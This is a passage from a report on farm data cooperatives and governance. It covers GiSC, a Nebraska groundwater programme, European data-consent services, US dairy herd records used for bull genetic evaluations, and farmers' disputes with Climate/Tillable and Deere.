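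Tiller told Congress in 2015 that GiSC would pay patronage dividends from its profits. By 2017 he was making a weaker promise, that members would receive benchmarks, analysis "and/or member patronage". Neither that testimony, the 2018 coverage nor the university's 2020 profile reports a payment. GiSC very probably never paid a dividend, since it was short of capital and unlikely to have had much profit to share.

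GiSC influenced large companies mainly through voluntary industry codes. It helped write data policy for the Texas Farm Bureau and then the national federation, and Tiller sat on the interim board that hired Todd Janzen to run Ag Data Transparent, according to Sullivan in *GISC*. There is no sign that it ever negotiated its members' own terms with Deere, Monsanto or another large platform. In 2017 Tiller said of the companies' licence agreements that "we may need to decide if we, as growers, can accept these EULAs", which suggests that GiSC lacked the bargaining power to propose different terms.

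### How a water district became GiSC's customer

GiSC found steadier work in western Nebraska, where the Twin Platte Natural Resources District (2019), a local public body that manages groundwater, signed an agreement with the cooperative in July 2019 to collect irrigation data. The parties hoped that better records would prevent regulation of how much water growers could pump.

An engineer measures how fast a well pumps, and the well's electric meter shows how long it ran. A well that delivers 800 gallons a minute for 24 hours pumps 1,152,000 gallons, or about 3.5 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). On a hypothetical 130-acre field, that is about a third of an inch of water. GiSC's software turns the readings into a daily figure for each grower. The district uses the same data to improve the groundwater models it bases its plans on, according to High Plains Journal's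 *Collaboration brings new water management tool to Ogallala Aquifer irrigators*.

By August 2020, growers in half of the project area had adopted the system, which covered 3,200 wells. By the time of a 2025 funding application, every grower in the district was taking part, according to the Twin Platte Natural Resources District's *Managing Groundwater at the Next Level*. The district also reported that pumping had fallen enough for it to expect much lower targets for restoring streamflow. It had reason to stress success because it was seeking funding, but full participation is easy to check. No other crop data scheme described here has come close to that level of participation.

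The application budgets $1,398,000 over three years for operating and improving GiSC's platform, now called AgHub, an average of $466,000 a year from a single public customer. If all 1,400 members GiSC had in 2017 had paid the later $500 fee, it would have received $700,000. GiSC set out to bargain for growers across the country, but it now works as a contractor that a public body pays to hold growers' water records.

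Growers benefited from this. They own the data, and they had a stronger reason to supply it than any seed company could offer, because the alternative might have been limits on their wells. They also had something the district wanted, so this is the closest GiSC came to having leverage. The district pays for the service and growers get a useful tool free or cheaply, but they have had to let the body that could regulate them see how much they pump.

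### Do board seats amount to control of data?

Most American growers in a cooperative belong to a supply cooperative, which sells them seed, fertiliser and fuel and often buys their grain. Agtegra, in the Dakotas, is a large example. A supply cooperative's agronomists collect soil tests, application records and prescriptions, so it can hold a long history of a member's fields even if it does not call itself a data cooperative.

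Oemichen reports that many farmers trust cooperatives with their data more than they trust private companies, and he thinks they are right to. Farmers own the cooperative and can sit on its board, and he says they know it isn't selling their data to outsiders. He also points to the Farm Credit System, a network of borrower-owned lenders that has policies against sharing farmers' data. Ownership makes such policies more likely, but members have to ask for them. Farmers vote for a director only once every few years, and directors also have to deal with fertiliser prices, grain storage and debt, so rules on aggregated data will decide few elections.

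Cooperatives also often use other companies' software. When a cooperative's agronomist enters a member's records in a vendor's program, the vendor's contract may determine whether those records can be used to train a model, and the member has no vote at the vendor. Tiller saw another problem in selling inputs and advice together, and told AgFunderNews that he had long wanted a data cooperative free of the conflict that comes with selling physical products.

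Supply cooperatives pay patronage dividends in proportion to members' purchases, so if data becomes valuable, the members who supply the most data may not receive the most money. Suppose a cooperative uses members' records to train a model that saves it money, and it returns 1 percent of each member's purchases as a dividend. A member who buys $200,000 of inputs and supplies no records receives $2,000, while one who buys $50,000 and supplies ten years of yield maps receives $500. The cooperative could reward data separately, but its board would have to decide what a yield map was worth.

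A cooperative's director can still demand to see the vendor's contract, put AI training to a vote of members, or require an annual report on who received the data. Companies that sell software to farmers don't have to answer such requests from customers. Members of a supply cooperative control their data to the extent that their directors use these powers, and a Swedish case shows that directors may do something quite different.

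### Permission services in Europe

The European services mostly leave data where it is stored and manage the farmer's permission to move it. Few of them would count as data cooperatives under the EU's Data Governance Act, which limits membership to individuals and smaller firms.

| | Who runs it | Main funding | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| JoinData (Netherlands) | A cooperative of farm businesses and organisations | Its members, then fees from data users | In use in dairy and pig farming in 2024 |
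| DjustConnect (Belgium) | ILVO, a Flemish public research institute | Public money and partners | Operating as a public-backed exchange |
| Agronod (Sweden) | A company with six equal owners | Its owners and SEK 120 million from the state | Expanding in 2026 |
| Agdatahub (France) | A company with farm-sector, technology and public investors | Investors and state support | Liquidated in 2024, then taken over |

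JoinData dates from 2017. According to Boerderij (2025), agribusiness companies and organisations founded it to give farmers a say over their farms' data. The early members were the supply cooperative Agrifirm, the cattle-breeding cooperative CRV, the dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina, the farmers' organisation LTO and EDI-Circle, an organisation for electronic data exchange. Rabobank, a cooperative bank, joined later. Dutch farmers own several of these businesses, so they own JoinData indirectly; a dairy farmer, for example, can vote in FrieslandCampina, which votes in JoinData.

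Within a few years, about 16,500 farmers were connected to JoinData and 40 organisations received data through it. Farmers can log in to see which companies may receive which data, and switch each permission on or off. Every permission covers one stated purpose and lasts for a period the farmer sets, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Gemakkelijk en veilig data delen met Mijn JoinData*. In April 2019 Lely, which makes milking robots, announced that it would join, and its customers would be able to revoke permissions themselves (van der Boom, 2019, *Lely gives farmers more control over data*). This was valuable because machinery makers hold data that farmers otherwise have trouble reaching.

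JoinData's closest thing to a rule on AI training is its purpose rule. Under it, a feed company with permission to receive milk figures for a ration plan should not use them to train a general model. But a purpose worded as "improving our services" might cover a great deal. Withdrawing permission or deleting records does not change models already trained. Mendonça and colleagues credit JoinData with letting farmers pool their data, and cooperatives in general with helping them negotiate better terms. In its daily work, JoinData is more like a permissions register, and companies pay it for the connection. JoinData calls farm data "a gold mine" on its website, yet it planned to charge farmers a small fee.

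DjustConnect, a data exchange in Flanders, grew out of work by the public institute ILVO with the farmers' union Boerenbond and with feed, dairy and cattle-breeding businesses. Companies request particular data, and farmers accept or refuse on a dashboard. Because farmers grant permission to a recipient, they have more oversight of who gets their data than of what the recipient's model later does with it. Farmers have no votes in ILVO, which runs the exchange, but as a public institute it has less reason than a feed company to favour one recipient over another.

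### Agronod, and owners who hold the data

Agronod is a Swedish farm data exchange whose owners also own the databases behind it. In 2020, the grain cooperative Lantmännen, the Federation of Swedish Farmers, the advisory body Hushållningssällskapet and the livestock cooperative Växa agreed to build it. The dairy cooperative Arla and the meat company Scan joined in 2022. The Swedish agriculture agency awarded it SEK 50 million in 2022 and SEK 70 million in 2024, together about €11 million. If the data owner consents, Agronod takes records from existing systems and passes them to its climate calculator Agrosfär, its owners' services or outside customers.

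Sweden's competition authority examined Agronod when its owners notified the authority of a planned change in the company's status. Konkurrensverket's *Anmälan om företagskoncentration* (2024) explains that Lantmännen owned the larger of the country's two competing crop management systems, Växa owned the larger of the two main cattle systems, and Hushållningssällskapet ran the largest soil-mapping service. The authority worried that Agronod could become a gatekeeper, deciding who received farm data and on what terms, and that its owners would have reason to favour their own services. Most market participants who commented raised risks or problems. The agriculture agency had warned in a 2021 preliminary study that a platform built largely with public money might favour its private owners. The agency made openness a condition of the grants, but it checks compliance only until the end of 2026.

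On 28 November 2024 the authority sent the owners a draft decision to intervene. Within a week they removed their vetoes over Agronod's strategy, and on 9 December they withdrew the notification, arguing that they no longer jointly controlled the company. The authority closed the case without judging whether the change solved the competition problems.

Konkurrensverket, the Swedish competition authority, then opened a second inquiry, into events of 2023 and 2024. Improvin, which sells a rival climate calculator, and one of its customers had asked for direct access to crop data in Dataväxt's system. Lantmännen and Dataväxt, which it controls, sent them to Agronod instead, and neither got the data. The authority ended this inquiry in March 2026, after Lantmännen said Dataväxt would in future offer direct access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Konkurrensverket's *Misstänkt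 missbruk av dominerande ställning och konkurrensbegränsande samarbete* (2026) makes no finding on whether the earlier conduct was lawful.

Lantmännen, a cooperative owned by Swedish farmers, steered a rival service away from data the farmers had entered, which left them fewer companies to choose from. Some members may have approved, since they share in Lantmännen's profits, but the episode is strong evidence that electing a cooperative's board does not by itself give farmers control of their data.

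Agronod has since set up a farmers' council, which it describes as a complement to its board. It has also begun to work with the company behind Agda.ai, an AI service for farmers, which it says will help farmers get more use from their data. Farmers control the flow of their data through consent, but Agronod has announced no rule specific to AI training. From the 2026 harvest, growers in Lantmännen's low-climate-impact grain programme can use automated data to track the effect of their measures (Lantmännen).

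### The end of Agdatahub

Agdatahub launched in 2020 with a portal where French farmers could manage consent to share data about plots, equipment and farming practice. Its director, Sébastien Picardat, said in Souveraine Tech's *Parce que souverainetés alimentaire et numérique vont de pair !* that the farm sector had founded Agdatahub to return the value of farm data to farmers. In March 2023 it raised €4.8 million from the oilseed group Avril, the cooperative group InVivo, the technology companies Capgemini and IN Group, and the public investor Banque des Territoires, according to Tech.eu's *Intermediary for agricultural data*.

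In July 2024, Agdatahub's board voted to put the company under public governance. The agriculture ministry announced that the platform's first uses would arrive by the end of the year, in areas such as animal genetics, beef and wine (Ministère de l'Agriculture, *Le conseil d'administration d'AgDataHub vote le passage de la société en gouvernance*, 2024). The company went into liquidation at the end of that year.

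In *Sharing agricultural data*, Lucas Eustache, a doctoral researcher at Université Paris Dauphine, attributes the failure partly to the fact that few applications became part of farmers' work and that sharing data brought farmers and manufacturers little immediate benefit. He adds that public funding did not last and that the government kept useful datasets closed, including its records of farm plots. The ministry's timetable supports his point about applications, since a farmer who joined in 2020 was still waiting for a use four years later. In 2025 a French free-software publisher took over the operation and promised more open and cooperative governance.

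### Why leverage was limited

Machinery makers usually already had the data that GiSC stored, because tractors sent it to them under terms the farmer had accepted. If every GiSC member had refused a deal, Deere would have kept the data it had and continued to receive more. Farmobile's device gave the farmer a separate copy but did not stop the manufacturer's modem from sending data.

GiSC was also too small to matter to a large platform. If each of its 1,400 members in 2017 had farmed 6,400 acres, as Tiller did, their total would have been about 9 million acres, or 4 percent of what FieldView manages now. With farms of average American size, the share would be well under 1 percent. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer would lose only $2.2 million if 1,400 farms left, but those farms could give a rival a model worth $41 million. GiSC did look for partners that might have become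 such rivals, but it brought them members more than data.

Limited funding made this worse, because a cooperative can't raise capital by offering investors control. But money alone would not have been enough. Agdatahub failed despite having far more public support than GiSC. Agronod has state grants and owners who run the main data systems, but its growers still depend on those owners.

The small daily benefit to growers explains more, because it kept membership low and records incomplete, and nobody would pay without members or good data. The Nebraska water programme overcame this problem by using data that meters already recorded to answer a question irrigators faced every day. Even there, growers gained a better tool and perhaps lighter regulation, but no control over the price of a seed company's software.

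Members of these organisations gained some oversight. Dutch farmers can now see and stop data flows that used to be invisible, and GiSC members stay out of the pool unless they choose to join. To gain leverage as well, growers would need their own organisation to receive their records first and hold the only complete copy. Crop machinery makes this hard, but dairy farmers have come closer because their own associations measure the milk.

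## Dairy herd records: farmers' data behind a national prediction model

Local associations of American dairy farmers have measured the milk of individual cows since 1905, and their pooled records now train a model that predicts how well a bull's daughters will milk. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), a non-profit that four branches of the dairy industry govern together, keeps the records in the National Cooperator Database and publishes the predictions. About 10,000 herds contributed in 2024. The database also held more than 11 million DNA profiles of cattle by mid-2025 and 13 million a year later.

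### From butterfat to bull lists

Buyers used to pay for milk by weight, and farmers commonly watered it down. The Babcock test, introduced in 1890, measured butterfat, so buyers began to pay for fat and farmers needed to know which cows produced it. Helmer Rabild, a Danish immigrant who worked for Michigan's agriculture department, set up the first herd testing association in 1905, modeled on Danish cooperatives, according to the University of Illinois' *Dairy sector boasts 100 years of successful herd data collection*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) soon hired him to start more across the country. *Data ownership, privacy, use, sharing and stewardship*, by CDCB's chief executive, João Dürr, traces the regular records to 1908.

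Testing shows a farmer which cows to keep. It shows much less about bulls, because they give no milk and farmers have to judge them by their daughters. USDA scientists compared daughters across many farms and published lists of the best sires. Artificial insemination spread from the 1930s, and frozen semen later let one bull father calves in herds on opposite sides of the country. A popular bull now had daughters on many farms, which made his rating more accurate but also meant that a mistake about him cost farmers more.

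### One cow's record

Cow 412 is an imaginary Holstein in Wisconsin. About once a month, a technician from the herd's association weighs her milk and takes a small sample. On this visit, the cow's milk for the day weighs 40 kilograms. A laboratory uses infrared light to measure the fat at 4 percent, or 1.6 kilograms for the day. It also counts somatic cells, the immune cells that multiply during an udder infection. The technician copies the farm's herd software file too, which records calvings, inseminations and illnesses. The whole service costs a farm about $25 a cow each year, according to Penn State Extension's *Reviewing the DHIA 202 Sheet*.

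Both files go to one of four dairy records processing centres, which merges them, corrects errors and puts every farm's entries into one format, according to CDCB's *Building Better Genetics Through Better Data* (2026). A whole lactation also has to be estimated from a handful of test days. The conversion factors for this are more than 30 years old, and CDCB has been collecting complete days' milkings on 11 farms to update them, according to its *Activity Report* (2025). Auditors check the technicians, meters, laboratories and processing centres every year.

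If the farmer has agreed to share, the centre sends cow 412's record to the National Cooperator Database. CDCB links it to her pedigree, to a breed association's scores for her build, and to her DNA profile if she has one. The model estimates how much of her yield came from her genes and how much from feed, climate and management, largely by comparing her with cows that lived under the same conditions. The result moves her sire's rating very slightly up or down.

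The results travel back along the same route. The processing centre adds the new evaluations to the farm's reports, and CDCB publishes the bull rankings that the farmer consults before buying semen for 412. CDCB adds new performance records only to the evaluations it issues in April, August and December, so a September test counts for nothing until December. It plans to add them monthly from 2027, according to Hoff (2026), in *What is an Evaluation?*

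Bull rankings also depend on which traits people value. CDCB's main index, Net Merit, converts a bull's predictions for milk, health, fertility and other traits into an estimate of lifetime profit. In the April 2025 revision, fat received 31.8 percent of the weight and protein 13 percent. Predicted large body size lowers a bull's score because big cows cost more to feed.

### Why a bull needs many daughters

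A genetic evaluation is a forecast of what an animal will pass on. Its reliability, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the true differences between bulls that the forecast captures. For a bull with n tested daughters, in the simplest case, it is

reliability = n / (n + k), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation between cows that comes from their genes. A daughter gets half her genes from her sire, and halving an effect quarters its variance, so differences between sires explain h²/4 of the variation among cows. The rest comes from the dam's genes, feed, weather and luck, and k is the ratio of that remainder to the sires' share. With a heritability of 0.3, which is typical for milk yield, k is 12.3. For disease in calves, CDCB's researchers found a heritability of about 2 percent, which makes k 199.

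| Tested daughters | Reliability, heritability 0.3 | Reliability, heritability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 1,600 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

If a bull's ten daughters average 500 kilograms more milk a year than comparable cows, the best forecast is that his future daughters will beat the average by about 45% of that, or 224 kilograms, because much of the lead is probably luck. With a hundred daughters, the forecast rises to 445 kilograms. A farmer with 200 cows who uses a dozen bulls will rarely have a hundred milking daughters of any of them, and will never have the 1,600 needed for calf health. Having daughters on many farms also helps separate a bull's genetic effect from the effect of herd management, which the formula leaves out. If all his daughters live in one well-run herd, good management may explain their higher yield.

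The formula has the same form as the invented one for the value of a yield model, with k in place of 2,000 farms. If a herd with five of a bull's hundred daughters stops sharing, his reliability falls from 0.890 to 0.885. But breeders introduce new bulls every year, and each starts with few daughters and low reliability. If a herd with five of a new bull's ten daughters stops sharing, his reliability falls from 0.45 to 0.29.

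DNA testing has changed how a young bull gets his first rating. Since 2009, USDA and later CDCB have combined performance records with genetic markers, places in the DNA where animals differ. In a teaching example in Washington State University's *Understanding and Using Genomic Selection in Dairy Herds*, heifers with one letter at a marker have offspring that give 100 pounds (45 kilograms) more milk fat than average, while heifers with a different letter have average offspring. Real evaluations add up the effects, nearly all tiny, of roughly 69,000 markers. The training set, which breeders call the reference population, consists of animals with both a DNA profile and performance data. After estimating the marker effects from these animals, the model can rate a newborn calf or even an embryo.

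For milking speed, a trait CDCB introduced in August 2025, bulls with only a DNA profile start at a reliability of 58 percent and bulls with tested daughters at 67 percent. Given the trait's heritability of 0.42, a bull would need about 12 daughters to reach 58 percent under the simple formula. A DNA sample can replace those daughters' records only because farmers measured thousands of other cows. Kristen Gaddis, a CDCB geneticist, points out that without performance records nobody could tell which genetic differences matter, and that the predictions need new records to stay accurate.

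### The handover from government

In a 2012 background paper, USDA reported a concern that DNA testing let breeders get accurate evaluations for animals without recording their performance, which could undermine the pool of records the evaluations depended on. This free riding would gradually make the predictions less accurate, but the damage might take years to show.

CDCB had existed since 1999 as a forum for herd associations, breed associations and artificial insemination companies. In October 2009 it formed a working group to plan for future data needs and who would pay for them. USDA wanted to hand over the routine service and keep the research, in line with a policy of helping industries become self-reliant. CDCB released its business plan in June 2012 and asked for comments by the end of July, which gave farmers little time to consider who should hold more than 50 years of their records.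 USDA recommended an open process but said it had no authority over the plan.

The transfer began in 2013 and finished in December 2015. Fees for genomic evaluations took effect on 22 March 2013, which Hoard's Dairyman (2013) described as a historic shift from a taxpayer-funded service. USDA's scientists kept full access to the database, but only for research, and still help develop the model.

### Who governs the database

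CDCB's board has twelve seats, three for each of four sectors: the organisations that collect records on farms, the processing centres, the breed associations, and the National Association of Animal Breeders, which represents the companies that sell bull semen. In the 2025 list, two of the twelve directors are listed under a farm's name, down from three in Cowsmo's *CDCB Board Welcomes New Member, Elects Officers* (2023). Farmers own many of the herd and breed associations, so they have more influence than this count suggests, but most of it is indirect.

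A Producer Advisory Committee of nine farmers discusses new traits and revisions to the merit index. Its outgoing chair, Greg Andersen, wrote in a newsletter from CDCB (2026) that the work let farmers say which information would most affect their profits. None of the crop platforms described so far gives farmers this kind of say in what the model should aim for. But the committee only advises, and the board appoints its members.

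CDCB signs a licence agreement with each organisation that supplies data. These agreements let it use the records for genetic evaluations and general herd statistics, according to CDCB's *Data Usage Request*. These uses are much narrower than the "any lawful purpose" that applies to pooled records at the Texas crop data cooperative GiSC. Under its agreements, CDCB could not, for example, give 412's records to a company that wanted to train a feeding model on them.

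CDCB's *For Collaborators* promises farmers that it never sells data and that no third party gets access unless the farm owner authorises it. But under CDCB's *External Data Requests* (2017), authorisation comes from the "provider", the organisation that supplied the data. CDCB sends commercial requests for raw records to the providers and takes no part in any deal, so whether anybody asks the farmer depends on the farmer's agreement with the association or processing centre. Dürr says that only producers, or whoever controls the animal, can authorise a use, which would settle the matter if every agreement along the chain reflected it.

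The same policy protects the model. CDCB publishes most of its results but not the estimated marker effects, which are the model's learned weights. Researchers who need the entire database must work on CDCB's or USDA's servers and cannot take a copy.

### What a farmer can refuse

Each herd has one of three sharing codes. Under code 1, records go from the herd's association to the processing centre and no further. Under code 2, they also go to the National Cooperator Database for CDCB and USDA to use, and code 3 adds any recipients the farm has authorised. A farmer can choose code 1 and still get the laboratory results and herd reports. Few crop data arrangements offer a comparable choice.

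Farmers have to ask their association or processing centre which code applies. CDCB and National DHIA, the herd associations' national body, have been building a website and phone app called the Herd Portal to show a herd's permissions in one place. The 2025 design was for a farm's trusted advisers, who could export the information for the owner. The portal appears not to have launched. CDCB's *Get to Know the Integrated System* still described it as under development in August 2026, and CDCB's summary of the year to September 2026 does not list it among the achievements.

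The rule for DNA profiles is stricter than the one for milk records. When a farmer submits an animal for a genomic evaluation, its profile enters the database automatically. Hoff explains that nobody can withdraw the profile after the first weekly evaluation that includes it, although by default CDCB does not exchange it with partners abroad. Farmers can still decline to test other animals.

### What sharing earns

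CDCB charges a fee for genomic evaluations, in addition to the laboratory's charge. It gives discounts, which it calls cooperator credits, to herds that share records.

| Heifer's herd | CDCB's fee per heifer |
|---|---|
| Outside the United States and Canada | $8 |
| Canada | $6 |
| United States, shares no qualifying records | $4 |
| United States, shares milk records | $2 |
| United States, shares milk, conformation and health records | $0 |

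To earn the milk credit, a herd needs at least four tests in the past year and official evaluations for at least half of its eligible first-time milkers, or for 100 of them, according to CDCB's *Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding Service Fee Schedule* (2024). CDCB recalculates the credits three times a year from what the herd has contributed. Carrillo's *CDCB Overview and System* (2026) shows the same credits in effect in May 2026.

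The credit for sharing everything is at most $4 a heifer. A farm with 1,000 cows that tests 400 heifers a year would save up to $1,600, while its milk recording would cost about $25,000, so no farmer would start recording for the credit. For a farmer who already records, sharing costs almost nothing extra, and the credit is a small reward for agreeing. In 2024 the board formed a task force to strengthen the incentives, so it evidently doubts that the credit is enough.

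Breeding companies pay more. CDCB charges a one-time fee of $1,600 for a bull whose evaluation helps to sell semen, or $800 if a cooperating American company controls him. Over 50,000 doses, the $800 fee comes to 1.6 cents a dose. CDCB's revenue rose by 12.5 percent to $10.8 million in 2024, mainly because of evaluations of foreign females. CDCB pays no dividends, and farmers receive their share as cheaper tests and better bulls. It put that year's surplus of about $1.9 million into reserves and spent $1.6 million on research.

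### Three reasons for success, tested

Hutchins and Hueth (2023) argue in *100 years of data sovereignty* that the programme has lasted because it overcomes free riding by rewarding members who supply data, makes records compatible through uniform standards, and controls access and use through cooperative governance. Hutchins, an agricultural economist, argues that other farm sectors may have one or two of these features but that dairy is unusual in having all three.

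A farmer who shares records gets more reliable predictions for the farm's own animals as well as the fee credit. The monthly test, unlike GiSC's tools, is useful to the farm even if no other herd takes part. Free riding continues, though, because CDCB publishes its bull rankings, and a farmer who records nothing can use them to buy the same semen. In 2025 the database received records on 3.79 million cows in 9,289 herds, according to CDCB's *National Cooperator Database*. The country has roughly 9.5 million dairy cows, so about six in ten contribute nothing to the annual count. The system still works because the other four in ten provide plenty of data for milk yield, where more records now add little accuracy. They are less adequate for health traits, and the April 2026 evaluation had 11,922 records for feed efficiency, compared with 112 million for lactation.

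The claim about standards is strongest for the traditional milk test. In 2021 Dürr described sensor data as growing fast, in a disorderly way and without standards or quality checks. Collars, cameras and milking robots send their readings to the manufacturers' own systems, as tractors do. CDCB did combine data across manufacturers for its milking speed trait, which it built from meter readings on 121,662 cows, using equipment from 11 manufacturers that each measure differently. The trait still excludes readings from milking robots.

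The case is weakest on governance. Breeding companies sell the bulls that the model ranks, and they also sit on the board of the organisation that produces the rankings. In 2025 the chair came from their trade association. Three of the six members of the team that reviews each evaluation before publication work for breeding companies, and the other three work for breed associations. Involving these people makes sense because they know the bulls and will notice an absurd result. Four of the six experts who advise on methods are university scientists. The industry's involvement may also be why the companies accept a common ranking. Still, the arrangement is "cooperative" more in the sense that organisations have agreed to work together than in the sense that farmers control it.

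Private evaluations compete with the shared one. Zoetis, an animal health company that submits DNA samples to CDCB for its customers, also sells its own predictions of disease risk, from models trained on herd records it gathered itself. CDCB introduced a "Powered by CDCB" mark in 2024 so that buyers could tell which predictions came from the common database. Competition gives farmers an alternative if CDCB neglects a trait, but it also means that records of new traits can end up in a company's private pool, where farmers have no directors or advisory committee.

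Public money should be added to Hutchins and Hueth's three reasons. USDA organised the associations, built the database and paid for the evaluations until 2013, and in 2025 CDCB was still replacing a data-intake system that USDA had developed in the 1970s. The product was already indispensable by the time users had to pay for it, an advantage GiSC did not have.

Dairy farmers have an unusual way to press for better terms. Because their associations take the first measurement, a herd that switched to code 1 would cut off CDCB but keep its own reports. If thousands of herds switched, ratings for new bulls would become less reliable within a few years, which would hurt the semen companies. There is no sign that farmers have ever organised such a threat, which would also damage ratings they use themselves. In practice they have had more oversight than bargaining power.

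### New Zealand's compulsory database

New Zealand made herd testers responsible for sharing data. Under the New Zealand Dairy Board's *Terms and Conditions of Herd Testing Licences* (2000), anyone who tested cows in two or more people's herds needed a licence and had to supply all their testing data to a national database. They could give the data to others only as an access code allowed. An industry tribunal had drawn up the code, and the board could use the data as it saw fit within it. The tribunal also settled disputes, and a tester that broke the rules had 30 days to fix the breach before it could lose its licence.

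The Dairy Industry Restructuring Act of 2001 and its regulations made it a legal duty to supply data to what is now the dairy core database. DairyNZ, which farmers fund through a levy, later took over management of the database from Livestock Improvement Corporation, a farmer-owned cooperative that also sells bull semen. This separated the database from one of the companies with the most to gain from it. A panel decides on applications for access.

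A New Zealand farmer who tests cannot choose the equivalent of code 1, and can stay out of the pool only by giving up testing and the herd reports that come with it. In return, the pool includes every tested herd, and a competing breeding company can apply to an independent panel instead of persuading a rival. Individual farmers have less power to refuse than American farmers do, but the rules that bind everyone are more public and easier to enforce.

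### Ireland's shared federation

The Irish Cattle Breeding Federation dates from the late 1990s, when the country's breeding records were spread across separate organisations. Farm organisations own it jointly with milk recording bodies, breed societies and artificial insemination companies. CDCB's board also includes breeding companies, but it has no seats for general farmers' organisations, which in Ireland can represent farmers who don't belong to a herd or breed association.

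Ireland also reduced gaps in its breeding records by using calf registration. European law requires farmers to register every calf so that the authorities can trace disease. The federation linked its own recording to that process, so a farmer enters a birth once, and the date, the dam and, if the farmer gives it, the sire also go into the breeding database. The database covers beef cattle as well as dairy cows. It still receives milk yields only from farmers who choose to pay for recording.

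## Protests, withdrawal and lawsuits against farm data platforms

Farmers who dislike what a platform does with their records can leave, complain publicly or sue the company. One data partnership ended in 2020 because of a day of online anger. Lawsuits that began in 2022 led Deere to open up its repair software in 2026. British farmers are now arguing about a proposed data exchange.

When a farmer leaves a platform, the company loses next season's records and any subscription. The loss is tiny unless thousands leave together, as the earlier calculations on withholding data showed. Public protest works by threatening a company's reputation. The company gives way because it fears losing customers, even if none has left. A protest can succeed in a day, but only over something the public knows about. A lawsuit threatens the company with damages, legal bills and forced disclosure of internal records.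 It can work on a company that doesn't care about farmers' data or goodwill, but it takes years and needs a law that the company has arguably broken.

### The Tillable affair

In October 2019 the Climate Corporation, the Bayer division behind FieldView, announced a partnership with Tillable, a Chicago start-up that ran a website for renting farmland. Tillable leased land from its owners, took bids from farmers and sublet it. American farmers rent about 40 percent of the country's farmland, in a market worth $32 billion a year, according to Feedstuffs (2020). Under the plan, tenants could choose to send FieldView records to their landlords through Tillable to prove they had looked after the land.

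Tillable also wrote to thousands of landowners, many of whom already had tenants, offering cash up front for a lease. Parker Smith, who grows maize and soybeans near Champaign, Illinois, and rents about three-quarters of his land, was upset to learn that Tillable had written to his landlords. He paid Climate to manage his yield and fertiliser records, and said in KPBS's *An Airbnb For Farmland Hits A Snag* that anyone who had them could "roughly figure out how much money a guy was making". A rival bidder could use that to offer a rent he couldn't match. Smith remembered the letters arriving some months before the row, but LexBlog (2020) dates them to February 2020.

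On Thursday 13 February the anger spread on AgTalk, a long-established web forum for farmers, and then on Twitter. Farmers accused Tillable and Climate of trafficking in their data. Some of Tillable's rent offers were too high or too low, but others were alarmingly close to what someone could have worked out from FieldView records. Farmers also noticed that Tillable's chief executive, Corbett Kull, had founded a company that Climate later bought and used to develop FieldView.

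Climate ended the partnership on Friday 14 February, "little more than 24 hours" into the row, according to Schrimpf's *Climate Corp. Nixes Tillable Agreement*. Climate's chief executive, Mike Stern, said the decision followed feedback from customers. He said Climate never shared farm data with partners without customers' consent, had not enabled any sharing with Tillable and had no stake in the company. Kull said nobody had yet built the connection and Tillable had never had access to FieldView data. The argument continued through the weekend.

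Kull later said in CropLife's *Tillable CEO Gives Insight on Climate Breakup, Next Steps* that Tillable had estimated rents from county averages for yield, rent and soil productivity, and had taken addresses and field boundaries from property tax records. This explanation fits the pattern farmers noticed. Offers based on county averages would be too high for poor fields, too low for good ones and about right for ordinary ones, whereas offers based on actual yield maps should have been close much more often. The accusation was therefore probably false.

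Farmers had no way to check the two denials, such as a log of every transfer out of a FieldView account. LexBlog also found the contract ambiguous. The licence agreement let Climate share "information" with partners whose accounts the farmer had linked, and the privacy statement referred to "data", but neither passage used the agreement's own term for field records, "Customer Farm Data".

The farmers wanted the companies to stop trading data, and they threatened to give up a service that many of them paid for. Climate lost little by dropping the deal, since work on the connection had not begun. In their statements, neither company offered clearer terms, an audit or a say for farmers in choosing later partners. Tillable could also keep sending letters to landlords. Kull said that Tillable was not going away, that sign-ups had reached a record after the row and that 12,000 farmers were using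 the site. FieldView had about 60 million paid acres at the time and now manages more than 220 million. The two figures may not count the same thing, but they suggest that farmers did not leave in large numbers for good.

Schrimpf thought the reaction was excessive. He argued that farmers will get value from their data only if they can move it between systems, which the cancelled connection would have allowed. A careful tenant might have liked to show a landlord ten years of fertiliser records. But once a few tenants had done that, landlords might have started to expect it of everyone, and a farmer who refused would have seemed to be hiding something.

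### Deere's repair software

The Deere disputes were about a narrower kind of data, the readings and fault codes inside the machine. When a sensor detects a problem, the tractor's computers store a code. Some emissions faults put the engine into a reduced-power "limp mode" until someone with the right software resets it, and a new electronic part may not work until software pairs it with the machine. According to the FTC, which sued the company, Deere made the only tools that could do all of these repairs and gave them only to its dealers. Farmers therefore had to pay a dealer to fix some of the faults their machines recorded.

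At least 17 farms in several states sued Deere in 2022, according to *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (Neeley, 2026). They accused the company of monopolising repairs and sought to recover what they said dealers had overcharged them. On 6 April 2026, Deere agreed to pay $99 million and to supply the digital tools for maintenance, diagnosis and repair for ten years. John Deere (2026) stressed that there was "no finding of wrongdoing".

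The settlement money would cover between 26 and 53 percent of the overcharges, compared with 5 to 15 percent in a typical case, according to a report quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). If all of the 200,000 or more eligible customers claim, that would be less than $500 each before legal costs, though actual payments will depend on how many hours of dealer labour each customer paid for. The settlement's website gives an estimate of $293.9 million to $648 million for the value of access to repair tools, far more than the cash, but the estimate comes from people who want the court to approve the deal.

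The regulators' case against Deere overlapped with the farmers'. The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined them a month later, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*. Four days after the farmers settled, Judge Iain Johnston questioned whether their deal had left the regulators anything to argue about (Koenig, 2026, *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*). The regulators settled on 8 July. Deere and the farmers then agreed that both settlements should cover the same repair tools, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

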